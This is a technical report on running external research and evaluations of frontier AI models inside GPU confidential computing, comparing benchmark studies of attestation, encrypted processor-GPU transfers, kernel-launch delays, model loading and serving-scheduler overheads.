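# Engineering obstacles to running frontier-scale research inside confidential computing

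## Confidential computing on GPUs and what research on large models needs from it

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a program run on a machine without the machine's operator being able to read or alter the data the program is using. It matters for AI research when a team outside an AI company wants to study one of the company's models, perhaps one with 400 billion parameters. The team wants to see what the model computes internally, and perhaps to change it, which a chat window doesn't allow. The company is willing to let the team do this, but it will not hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run the model anywhere.

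Outside teams usually get much less than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often limit external evaluators to sending prompts and reading the answers, and give them days rather than weeks. If the evaluators' code could run next to the weights on a sealed machine that released only results, the company could allow deep access without giving away a copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access, meaning that the evaluator can run arbitrary processes on the model without copying its parameters.

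### The sealed machine

An ordinary virtual machine (VM) runs on a share of a server, and the hypervisor, the host software that manages the VMs, can read everything inside it. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. Hardware-isolated environments like these are generally called enclaves or trusted execution environments.

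Large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices outside the processor's protection. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode (CC mode) extends protection to the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined the system on an H100 GPU. They point out that CC mode also needs a confidential VM on the processor side, because the VM holds the GPU's driver and all the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU. A GPU that starts in CC mode runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, agrees on encryption keys with the driver inside the confidential VM, and hides most of its control registers from the host. When Gu and colleagues scanned the register space with CC mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, and only 1,042 fields still gave a value.

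Attestation lets the developer check remotely that these protections are in place before releasing any weights. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded on it, and signs a report of its measurements with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The processor's report covers the software in the confidential VM, and the GPU's report covers its firmware, driver and configuration. The GPU's report holds 64 measurement records, which the verifying software compares with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and a single mismatch causes the GPU to fail attestation. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), programs can use the GPU only after attestation has succeeded. Because any edit to the measured software changes the hash, attestation suits a production service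 that runs the same image for weeks better than a researcher who rewrites code all day.

Confidential computing also fits research poorly because it is designed to protect the weights from the machine's operator, not from code running inside the protected environment. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, handles this by keeping the program inside small and fixed. The program only loads and runs a model, and all parties can audit its source code. The guide leaves interpretability research, fine-tuning and training out of scope. A research team brings its own code, which runs where the weights are exposed, so the developer has to approve that code or control what leaves the environment.

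### From encrypted disk to GPU memory

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer encrypts the model weights before putting them in cloud storage. The confidential VM copies in the encrypted files but cannot yet read them. To get the decryption key, it sends a key-management service its attestation report, which includes a public key the VM has just generated. If the service accepts the report, it encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back, so only this VM can recover it.

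The VM then decrypts the weights in its own memory. Software inside the VM can read them as plain numbers, but the memory chips hold ciphertext because the processor encrypts everything it writes to them.

The GPU cannot read this private memory, so the VM encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and places them in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can also read. This extra encryption and copying causes much of the overhead of CC mode. The weights then cross PCIe, the link between processor and GPU, still encrypted. The GPU decrypts them, checks that nobody altered them on the way, and writes them into the compute protected region, the part of its memory that CC mode isolates.

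Model weights sit unencrypted in the protected region of GPU memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU has to work on plaintext, so code and data must be unencrypted in its memory while it runs. This rules out the claim in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) that the weights are encrypted in GPU memory too. The weights are protected by access rules. A hardware firewall blocks the host from reading the region, and a compute engine that has accessed the region can no longer reach any unprotected memory. The memory chips share a package with the GPU, and the threat model excludes attackers who would cut the package open to probe them.

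In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran a large matrix multiplication on a B300 GPU in CC mode and got 99.8% of the normal speed. A chain of 96,000 such multiplications took 0.12% longer than normal. A test that mainly moves data within GPU memory ran at 91% of normal speed, which Yin and Wang still consider a modest drop. For a research team, this means that arithmetic on weights already loaded takes almost no extra time, and the slowdown comes from moving data into or out of the GPU. On a server with several GPUs, data also moves between them, and whether CC mode encrypts that traffic depends on the hardware generation.

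NVIDIA opened CC mode on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, for early access in July 2023 and for general use in February 2024. It added Blackwell, the generation of the B200 and B300, to its white paper in August 2025. NVIDIA announced Rubin in January 2026, and in July *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. A Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack. The trade site StorageReview calls it the first platform to offer that. The detailed measurements predate these racks. Gu and colleagues tested an H100, Asad and Grunseid tested B200s, and Yin and Wang tested mainly B300s and a smaller Blackwell card.

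### What happens when a model runs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of a stack of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplying large matrices. For each token, a layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. Most interpretability research studies these activations.

A GPU kernel is the small program that the GPU runs for one such operation, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The CPU starts each kernel with a kernel submission, which is an instruction to run it. A single pass through a model takes many submissions. Asad and Grunseid built a stripped-down model for timing, with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and a few closing steps. Each pass needed about 181 submissions.

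In eager mode the processor sends those submissions one at a time. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single submission. This is useful on an ordinary GPU, but it matters much more in CC mode, where each submission takes longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. CUDA graphs are awkward for research, however. Researchers like to attach hooks, which are their own code for reading or changing activations at a chosen layer, and any hook code that runs on the processor does not run again when the GPU replays the graph.

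A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy for a relatively long time. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through every layer. To avoid repeating work, the software keeps a KV cache, which stores the "key" and "value" vectors that the attention layers have computed for all the tokens so far. A decode pass may last only a few milliseconds, so a small fixed delay each time work is submitted to the GPU slows decode proportionally much more than prefill. Serving software reduces the delay per token by handling many requests in one batch, since one pass then produces a token for each of them.

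The memory all this takes depends on numerical precision. BF16 stores each number in two bytes, while FP8 uses one byte and stores values less precisely. The weights of the 400-billion-parameter model from the opening example therefore take up 800 GB in BF16 and 400 GB in FP8. Asad and Grunseid found 183 GB usable on a B200, so the weights alone need five such GPUs in BF16 or three in FP8. A server with eight 80 GB H100s could not hold the BF16 weights. The KV cache and any activations the team wants to keep need additional memory.

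### Research workloads in order of demand

Charnock and colleagues sort access into black-box (queries and outputs), grey-box (some internals, such as activations or output probabilities) and white-box (activations, gradients and fine-tuning). That is a ranking by how much the evaluator may see. Ranked by what the hardware has to do, the work looks like this:

- Prompting asks for nothing that a commercial service does not already do, so CUDA graphs, large batches and every other serving optimisation remain available.
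- Reading activations uses the same forward pass, but the GPU must also copy vectors out of the protected region, in amounts that grow with the number of layers and tokens under study.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction, which is little extra arithmetic but requires the team's operation to run in the middle of the pass, at the right layer, for every token.
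- Gradients, which show how sensitive an output is to each input or weight, require a backward pass through the layers, and the GPU has to hold on to activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.
- Fine-tuning repeats that cycle many times and changes the weights, so it needs room for gradients and for the optimiser's running averages, unless the team trains only a small add-on to the model.
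- Full training does the same for every weight from the beginning, on far more data, with many servers exchanging results throughout.

Tlaie and Farrell suggest how evaluators would use activations, gradients and fine-tuning. Evaluators would feed activations to sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into more readable features. Gradients can expose a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave. Fine-tuning lets an evaluator compare a model's safety before and after someone adapts it. Unlike the lighter workloads, it also produces changed weights, which are nearly as valuable as the originals and so have to stay inside the protected environment too.

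Existing design work mostly concerns the top of this list. The guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers running a model on prompts. The benchmarks by Asad and Grunseid and by Yin and Wang focus on serving, although Asad and Grunseid also timed some training. Charnock and colleagues expect that privacy-preserving tools, including enclaves, will need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale.

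### Two ways of stating a slowdown

Overhead is the performance lost when CC mode is turned on, compared with the same hardware without it. Its percentage depends on whether it is measured as lower throughput or as more time per token. In one run by Asad and Grunseid, the small model Qwen3.5-9B on a single B200 produced 1,772 tokens per second with CC mode off and 1,179 with it on, which is 33% less throughput. Each decode pass, which served a batch of eight requests, went from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, which is 50% more time per token.

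Both figures are correct. If the running time grows by a fraction *a*, throughput falls by *a*/(1 + *a*). The two figures are nearly equal for small slowdowns, where 2% more time means 1.96% less throughput, but they differ widely for large ones. A job that takes twice as long has 100% added time and 50% lost throughput, and lost throughput stays below 100% however slow the job gets.

Even a single paper can report overhead in different units. Asad and Grunseid give the "CC tax" of the run above as 1.50×, a ratio of times. For another model, Qwen3-8B, on different serving software, they give a tax of 34.4%, which is lost throughput (from 3,828 to 2,513 tokens per second). Measured as time, the second run's overhead was slightly higher, at 52% more time per token against 50% more time for the first, even though 34.4% looks considerably better than 1.50×. The hardware can do better than in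 either run, and Asad and Grunseid put the loss of inference throughput at about 1 to 3% with well-configured software.

A team that must complete a fixed set of experiments should plan with added time. At the 50% rate, an experiment that takes seven days on an ordinary GPU would take ten and a half, and the rental bill would rise in proportion. A team that mistook the 33% loss of throughput for added time would book only a little over nine days. Lost throughput is more useful when the deadline is fixed, because it gives the share of planned experiments that will not get done. Outside evaluators often have fixed deadlines. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

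## The encrypted path between processor and GPU

Matrix multiplication on a B300 GPU runs at 99.8% of its normal speed in CC mode, but when Yin and Wang copied data from the confidential VM to the same GPU, the copy ran at about a fifth of its normal speed. How much CC mode slows an experiment on a single GPU therefore depends on how often, and in what way, the experiment uses the link between processor and GPU.

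Most of the detailed measurements come from people with a commercial interest. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai, both confidential-computing companies. Many of the B300 figures also come from single runs, because Yin and Wang had the machine for a limited time and have since returned it. They say they base their claims only on large effects. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), an academic team at the University of Virginia, also found data movement up to 19.7 times slower and kernel launches up to 5.31 times slower in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*.

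### How a transfer crosses

The GPU and its driver derive all the keys they agree on at startup from one master secret. Gu and colleagues list these keys for the H100. Software sees the H100's copy engines, the hardware units that move data between memories, as eight logical engines. Each logical engine has four keys, one for each direction of transfer for ordinary programs and one for each direction for the drivers, which makes 32 keys in total.

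When a researcher's script copies a tensor (an array of numbers) to the GPU, the data goes through the bounce buffer, as the model weights do. NVIDIA's CUDA driver, running in the VM, encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM, a cipher that also produces a tag for detecting tampering. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches the ciphertext, checks the tag and decrypts the data. Finally, the GPU sends back an encrypted signal that the transfer has finished, which the driver decrypts.

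When data is copied from the GPU to the processor, the GPU encrypts it and the processor decrypts it. Asad and Grunseid traced the encryption library while 8.25 GiB came back from a GPU and counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each. That matches the size of the bounce buffer, so the driver evidently splits a large copy into many pieces.

Transfers travel on secure copy channels, which are queues attached to the copy engines. Each channel keeps a counter for each direction and advances it with every message. The cipher uses the counter, so if the host replays an old message, the message's tag does not match. Both ends must therefore also handle a channel's messages in the same order.

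On an ordinary machine, the GPU reads the program's memory directly, without these steps. A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually allow direct access for confidential VMs too, but Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers as of NVIDIA driver version 590.

### How a kernel submission crosses

A kernel submission carries very little data because the kernel's code is normally on the GPU already. The processor sends only the arguments and a launch configuration, which specifies where the code is and how to divide the work. In CC mode the host must not read or change these either. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of confidential processors and GPUs, finds that encrypted transfers and the added delay in starting kernels are the main sources of overhead on confidential H100s.

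The exact route a submission takes is not public because the CUDA driver is closed source. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's calls to other software and saw it collect keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, a security processor on the GPU. In what they call "reasoned speculation", they infer that the driver encrypts the arguments and configuration, and that SEC2 fetches, checks and decrypts them inside the protected region before the kernel starts.

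NVIDIA publishes the source of the driver that manages unified virtual memory, a shared address space for processor and GPU, so a related route could be traced in full. On that route, a fixed instruction already on the GPU decrypts a second instruction into protected memory. The second instruction decrypts the actual commands and starts them on another copy engine. If ordinary submissions take a similarly indirect route, a delay of several microseconds is unsurprising.

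Based on traced system calls, Asad and Grunseid instead attribute the delay to an encrypted command channel to the GPU System Processor (GSP), the GPU's control processor. They also cite Gu and colleagues, whose findings offer poor support for this explanation. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the driver in the operating system's kernel, whereas CUDA handles launches in a separate driver that runs inside the user's program. The measured delay is the same under either explanation, but the difference matters for predicting how much a new driver could recover. Tinfoil (2026), another confidential-computing vendor, expects later NVIDIA drivers to take over some of the optimisations that applications now have to make themselves.

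### Bandwidth, streams and contexts

With CC mode on, sustained transfers from the VM to the B300 fell from 55.48 to 11.26 GB/s, and transfers back fell from 57.38 to 12.08 GB/s. Yin and Wang found similar confidential rates on other hardware, with about 11.5 GB/s on the RTX Pro 6000, a smaller Blackwell card, and 10.03 GB/s on an H200 from the older Hopper generation. A newer GPU evidently does not help. Filling the B300's 267 GiB of memory would take about 5 seconds at the normal rate and 25 seconds with CC mode on.

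Programmers usually speed up transfers with several CUDA streams, which are queues of GPU work that can run side by side, but this does not work in CC mode. On the RTX Pro 6000, a test program moved about 5 GB/s to the GPU no matter how many streams it used. On the B300, Yin and Wang copied 32 bytes at a time from the GPU, and each copy took 40 microseconds with one stream and 39 with sixteen. With CC mode off, sixteen streams cut the time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds.

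Opening more CUDA contexts increases bandwidth. A context holds the state a program keeps on the GPU, including its memory allocations, and most programs have only one. On the RTX Pro 6000, total bandwidth rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. On the B300, several concurrent processes, each with its own context, reached 34.18 GB/s to the GPU and 39.98 GB/s back, which is 62% and 70% of normal bandwidth. However, the number of contexts is limited. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) attributes the limit to the number of secure copy channels the GPU supports, and its earlier release notes for Hopper put the limit at 18.

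Yin and Wang call this a serialized bridge because all traffic within one context goes through a single queue. Asad and Grunseid saw something similar on a B200. With one context, going from 1 to 16 processor threads cut the transfer rate to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. They attribute this to encryption, which the current software runs on one processor core per GPU. A single core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s, so a measured rate near 10 GB/s looks plausible.

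Asad and Grunseid conclude that getting more encrypted bandwidth requires more GPUs. The B300 results contradict this, since a single GPU received 34 GB/s, well over what one core could encrypt. The one-core limit probably applies to each context, and Asad and Grunseid's thread test used only one context. Yin and Wang also tested the encryption explanation directly by switching off the processor's AES instructions. Without the basic instructions, two-way bandwidth fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, but switching off only the faster, wider versions reduced it by only 3.4%. Encryption on the processor is clearly part of the path, but faster encryption alone would not increase bandwidth much.

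Asad and Grunseid also report inconsistent bandwidth figures without reconciling them. Their test of different transfer sizes gives about 10 GB/s to the GPU for large transfers, but their section on links between GPUs gives 3.5 GB/s for the same path, compared with 51.6 GB/s with CC mode off. The lower figure is close to the 3.36 GB/s of encryption throughput that Yang and colleagues report. An older encryption library might explain it, since NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer for its faster encryption, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Sending 400 GB of weights through one context would take about 40 seconds at the higher rate and almost two minutes at the lower.

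### Copies that no longer run in the background

A common way to hide transfer time is to copy data in the background while the program does something else. To do this in PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use, the programmer marks the copy as non-blocking and uses pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can access it directly. In CC mode PyTorch still accepts the request, but Yin and Wang found that the calling thread waits until the whole transfer has finished. The program runs more slowly without giving an error. This affects code that saves activations while the model keeps computing, because it relies on that overlap.

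A GPU cannot read a confidential VM's private memory, so pinning that memory achieves nothing. NVIDIA's Hopper release notes list pinned host memory as unsupported and suggest unified virtual memory, which moves data between processor and GPU on demand, as a way to keep applications working. But in the worst case that Yang and colleagues measured, a kernel using unified virtual memory took 164,030 times as long as it did without confidential computing. If a research team relies on this method to run a model too large for GPU memory, the experiment could practically stop.

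### The price of one submission

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program, cc_probe, to measure how long submissions take without the noise of a real serving system. It calls CUDA directly, without Python or PyTorch. On a B200, one kernel submission took 3.45 microseconds with CC mode off and 15.7 with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about the same time in both modes, at 1.62 and 1.67 microseconds.

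They then used the program to imitate one decode step of a language model, with the 36 layers and roughly 181 submissions already described.

| How the step ran | CC mode off | CC mode on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in both rows, but the added delay occurs about 181 times in eager mode and once with the graph. NVIDIA's developer blog similarly recommends giving the GPU more work per launch, and describes the delay in submitting work as often the larger of the two overheads for inference. Graphs also help with a CUDA feature that lets one kernel begin before the previous one has finished. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, this feature loses its expected overlap in CC mode, except inside a CUDA graph.

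From these measurements Asad and Grunseid derive a simple rule, in which the time added to a decode step equals the number of submissions multiplied by about 12 microseconds. They check it against the Qwen3.5-9B run described earlier. That run used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, which records a CUDA graph in pieces and breaks it at every attention layer. They put the remaining submissions at about 185 per step:

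185 submissions × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 ms

The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds per step. Asad and Grunseid obtain the figure of 185 submissions by dividing this increase by the overhead per submission, and they do not report a separate count from the running system, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The overhead per submission is also uncertain. In the eager test, CC mode added 3,714 microseconds over 181 submissions, or about 20 microseconds each. At that rate, 111 submissions would explain the vLLM result. On a server with eight GPUs in one confidential partition, they measured about 31 microseconds per launch. They advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

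Yin and Wang disagree with this explanation. They also profiled vLLM, on a B300 with a larger model and 128 simultaneous requests, and attributed nearly all the lost time to small copies that allocate new memory at each step. They ruled out launch delays because eager mode slowed their tests equally with CC mode on and off, the opposite of what cc_probe shows. The two setups differ in GPU, model and batch size, so each explanation may hold for its own case. Both teams agree that the GPU's arithmetic is not the cause and found that software changes recover much of the loss.

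The cc_probe result is probably the more relevant of the two for research code, because an experiment with many small operations in eager mode resembles the first row of the table much more than it resembles a tuned serving system. The number of submissions per pass gives a rough estimate of the added time. A method that makes 1,000 submissions would take at least 12 milliseconds longer per pass, or about 20 at the rate from the eager test. That would at least double the running time of an experiment whose passes normally take 10 milliseconds, but it would be barely noticeable if each pass took a second.

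### Fixed costs that do not line up

The two papers give several fixed costs in microseconds that are easy to confuse, because they describe different operations.

| Figure | Operation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 330 µs | Setup for one copy from the VM to the GPU, inferred from timings | Yin and Wang, B300 |
| 40 µs (17 with CC mode off) | One complete copy of 32 bytes from the GPU | Yin and Wang, B300 |
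| 3 to 6 µs | Starting the cipher for a small transfer | Asad and Grunseid, B200 |
| About 12 µs added | One kernel submission | Asad and Grunseid, B200 |

Some of these measurements are consistent with each other. Asad and Grunseid measured 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB transfers, or about 31 microseconds per transfer. The cipher setup is then only a small part of the transfer time, and the total is close to the 40 microseconds that Yin and Wang measured for an even smaller transfer.

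The 330-microsecond figure does not match the copy times in Yin and Wang's own profile. They inferred it from timings inside the VM and from a profiler, without tracing the driver or the copy engine. In the same profile, a copy into memory that the program had already allocated took 31 microseconds, compared with 25 in normal mode. A copy that also allocated new memory took 1,389 microseconds, compared with 32. When Yin and Wang changed vLLM to keep reusing the same pinned memory, the model did not run any faster, which is evidence against allocation as the cause of the slow copies. Their cause remains unexplained.

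For planning, around 30 to 40 microseconds is a reasonable estimate for a small copy into already allocated memory. Code that creates new tensors and transfers them at every step could take over thirty times as long, so it is worth timing before a long run. Sending one large tensor is also much faster than sending many small ones. In Asad and Grunseid's test, the rate rose from 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB transfers to 7.21 GB/s for 1 MB and 9.64 GB/s for 64 MB.

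### Loading and swapping models

A team that compares checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in its training, has to send a full set of weights across the encrypted path for each one. Yin and Wang timed this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model whose files take up 59 GiB. Loading the model with vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds on both the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000.

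Such a long time cannot come from bandwidth alone. At the 11.26 GB/s that one context can sustain, 59 GiB would cross in under 6 seconds. The default loader reads, prepares and sends the weights largely one after another. Yin and Wang tried a series of faster versions on the B300:

| Loader | Time |
|---|---|
| Default | 287.1 s |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36.3 s |
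| With a reusable pool of eight CUDA contexts | 20.0 s |
| With the pool prepared in advance and closed in the background | 8.4 s |

The last two steps depend on how contexts behave in CC mode. Several contexts can send weights in parallel, but creating eight of them takes 5.2 seconds and closing them takes 3.9. A version that opened new contexts for each of the model's 15 files took 254 seconds, hardly better than the default. Opening the contexts once, before loading begins, removes most of that overhead from the wait.

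Yin and Wang ran every version of the loader with CC mode on, so the 34-fold improvement from 287 to 8.4 seconds measures how much a better loader helps. They describe it as a 34-fold slowdown in model loading, but the share of the 287 seconds that CC mode caused is unknown. Using eight threads alone made loading five times faster, which suggests that much of the delay was ordinary inefficiency. Even the best version moved only about 7.6 GB/s, less than a single context reached in the bandwidth test, so the encrypted path was probably not the only thing limiting its speed.

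The choice of loader matters a great deal for larger models. At the same rates, loading 400 GB of weights, enough for a 400-billion-parameter model in FP8, would take about 30 minutes with the default loader and just under a minute with the best one. Loading 20 checkpoints to compare them would take about ten hours with the default loader and less than 20 minutes with the best. These figures are rough because a model of that size needs several GPUs, which could load their parts in parallel.

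*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) compared swapping models on a GPU with confidential computing (CC) mode on and off. One H100 served three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, holding only one at a time. The 20-minute runs used different request patterns and different rules for when to switch models. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher with CC mode off, so turning CC mode on cut it by about 31 to 41%.

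Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate with CC mode on or off. The difference came from loading, which took significantly longer in CC mode, while unloading took at most a hundredth of a second in either mode. Loading mattered especially in this test because each answer was only 50 tokens long and the GPU spent less than half its time on inference even with CC mode off. The software also dates from 2024, before the faster loaders that Yin and Wang tested.

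Checkpoint comparisons can easily follow the same pattern of a long load and a short test. Unlike a public service, researchers know in advance what they want to run, so they can load each checkpoint once and run every planned prompt and measurement on it before loading the next. A team with 20 checkpoints and 50 tests then needs 20 loads, rather than the roughly 1,000 it would need if it ran each test across all the checkpoints in turn.

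## Inference speed, from production serving to interpretability hooks

On a single B200 in CC mode, Asad and Grunseid lost 39% of normal throughput with one serving setup and less than 1% with another. The difference comes from how often the serving software leaves the GPU waiting for the CPU. A commercial service can tune that software, but interpretability researchers add their own code to the model, which usually disables the most useful optimisation.

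### Waiting for one token

SGLang is an open-source program for serving language models, similar to vLLM. Between decode passes, its scheduler reads the new tokens back from the GPU, checks which answers are finished and prepares the next batch. On an ordinary GPU, SGLang overlaps this work with the GPU's computation. The scheduler requests a copy of the new tokens and continues without waiting for it. The GPU can start the next pass at once because it already has the tokens in memory.

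In CC mode, such background copies block the thread that requests them, so the scheduler cannot launch the next pass until the tokens arrive, and the GPU sits idle after finishing its current pass.

Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B on an unmodified release of SGLang. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, a loss of 38.9%. The share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and its power draw from 687 to 543 watts. With 16 or 32 requests, the throughput loss was between 34% and 35%.

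Increasing the batch size did not help here, although it usually makes a fixed delay less noticeable. CC mode added about 2.2 milliseconds per pass with 16 requests and 3.7 milliseconds with 64, calculated by dividing the batch size by the throughput. The scheduler probably has more work to do between passes when it handles more requests, and in CC mode the GPU waits for all of that work.

The comparison run used Nemotron-3-Super-120B, whose design forces SGLang to switch overlap off whether or not CC mode is on. CC mode reduced its throughput by only 1.7 to 2.8%. A pass through this larger model takes about four times as long, so the same delay would be a smaller percentage of it, though the paper treats the two runs as the same workload. Model size does not explain the whole difference, because CC mode added only about 0.4 milliseconds to each Nemotron pass with 64 requests.

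The fix for SGLang is to give the copy to a separate worker thread on the processor, which waits for the tokens while the scheduler launches the next pass. In one test, this reduced the time per token in CC mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid do not name the model in that test, but the times are close to those for Qwen3-8B, which took 5.48 milliseconds with CC mode off.

The loss of less than 1% comes from a different model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B. With 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, the patched server's throughput stayed within 0.6% of normal. Ten other combinations of prompt and answer length gave a median loss of 1.2% and a worst case of 6.5%. A small model such as Qwen3-8B has shorter forward passes, so any remaining delay would probably take up a larger share of each one.

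The paper is also inconsistent about whether the slow Qwen3-8B run used CUDA graphs. Its summary describes the run as eager, but a note to its closing table describes the decode passes of all single-GPU runs as graphed. If the note is right, graphs alone do not prevent the loss.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), written by employees of the vendor Tinfoil, reports a similar split on a B300. With software that NVIDIA had adapted to CC mode, Gemma 4 31B took as little as 1% more time per token. With unmodified vLLM and eight simultaneous requests, the same model lost 22% of its throughput on short prompts and answers, and 11% on prompts of 8,192 tokens.

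The adapted software included SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program. One of the TensorRT-LLM patches replaces some pinned memory with ordinary memory. Pinned memory is normally almost three times as fast for transfers to the GPU, but in CC mode Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB/s with pinned memory and 15 GB/s with ordinary memory.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on B300s with a patched SGLang. The model is too large for one B300, so the figures also reflect traffic between GPUs.

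Asad and Grunseid write that the worker thread was not yet standard in released serving programs as of June 2026. They add that developers working on the same fix had reported penalties of 40 to 87% without it, for other models under heavy load. A team that installs a standard release should therefore check for the worker thread or plan for the unpatched figures.

### When asynchronous scheduling backfires

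vLLM has a similar feature called asynchronous scheduling, which is on by default. It collects the output of one decode step while it prepares and launches the next. Yin and Wang ran Qwen3.6-27B on a B300 with 128 simultaneous requests and compared asynchronous with synchronous scheduling:

| Scheduling | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous (default) | 4,522 tokens/s, 23.64 ms per step | 3,550 tokens/s, 31.10 ms per step |
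| Synchronous | 4,153 tokens/s, 26.56 ms per step | 4,104 tokens/s, 26.92 ms per step |

Asynchronous scheduling saves about 2.9 milliseconds per step with CC mode off but adds about 4.2 milliseconds with it on. The copies cannot overlap in CC mode, and Yin and Wang think that vLLM also loses time coordinating them. The evidence for this coordination overhead is weak, because each step became only 0.7 milliseconds faster when they removed the extra CUDA stream and the waiting that goes with it.

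A single command-line flag turns off asynchronous scheduling. In this test, using the flag in CC mode cut the throughput loss from 21% to 9%, measured against the default setup on an ordinary GPU. Most of the remaining loss comes from synchronous scheduling, which also slows an ordinary GPU.

The flag helped less in other tests. In a separate series of runs with 128 requests, it raised throughput from 3,629 to 3,856 tokens per second, closing 22% of the gap to the 4,653 measured with CC mode off. With 512 requests, it made no real difference.

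Yin and Wang also tried the flag on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Throughput rose from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, which recovers about a quarter of the gap to the 5,282 reached by an ordinary GPU in the default setup. They report a recovery of about 80% because they compare it with an ordinary GPU that also uses synchronous scheduling. Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, so the lower figure is safer for planning.

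Synchronous scheduling helped most in a test that repeatedly moved saved KV caches from CPU memory back to the GPU. CC mode raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and synchronous scheduling lowered it to 413. This could help a team that asks many questions about the same few long documents, if the saved caches don't all fit on the GPU.

Yin and Wang also moved vLLM's blocking copy to a worker thread with a patch of about 30 lines. With 512 requests, throughput in CC mode rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. The patch closed about half of the gap between the two modes with 512 requests and about 31% with 128. They report closing up to 92% of the gap, but that figure is the share of normal speed that the patched server reached. They did not get to repeat the B300 runs. On an H200, the same idea improved confidential throughput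 by 6 to 7%.

Asynchronous scheduling did less harm on the H200, where it raised throughput by 10% outside CC mode and barely changed it in CC mode (3,106 tokens per second, against 3,133 with synchronous scheduling). A fixed delay takes up a larger share of each step on a faster GPU. The same vLLM workload lost about 10% of its throughput on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the B300.

Speculative decoding is another common optimisation to reconsider. The software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, which normally saves time but requires more exchanges between the CPU and GPU. When Verma and Drean enabled it, the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU roughly tripled.

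### Load, prompt length and older GPUs

Some very low overhead figures come from servers that were not busy. Yin and Wang sent 1.19 requests per second to GPT-OSS-120B on a B300 and lost only 1.1% of throughput. At that rate the GPU probably had time to spare. The result shows that the server kept up with those requests, but it doesn't measure the server's maximum throughput.

Long prompts also reduce the overhead, because prefill keeps the GPU busy with arithmetic. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, Stanford, 2025) reports less than 1% added latency for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on an H100 with inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

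Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a single heavily loaded H100 on a Google Cloud machine, sending 10 requests per second to Mistral-7B and 5 per second to Qwen3-30B-A3B. In confidential computing mode, total throughput fell 15.0% for Mistral, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17.5% for Qwen, from 994 to 820. The paper reports higher losses, 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the difference by the confidential throughput instead of the normal throughput.

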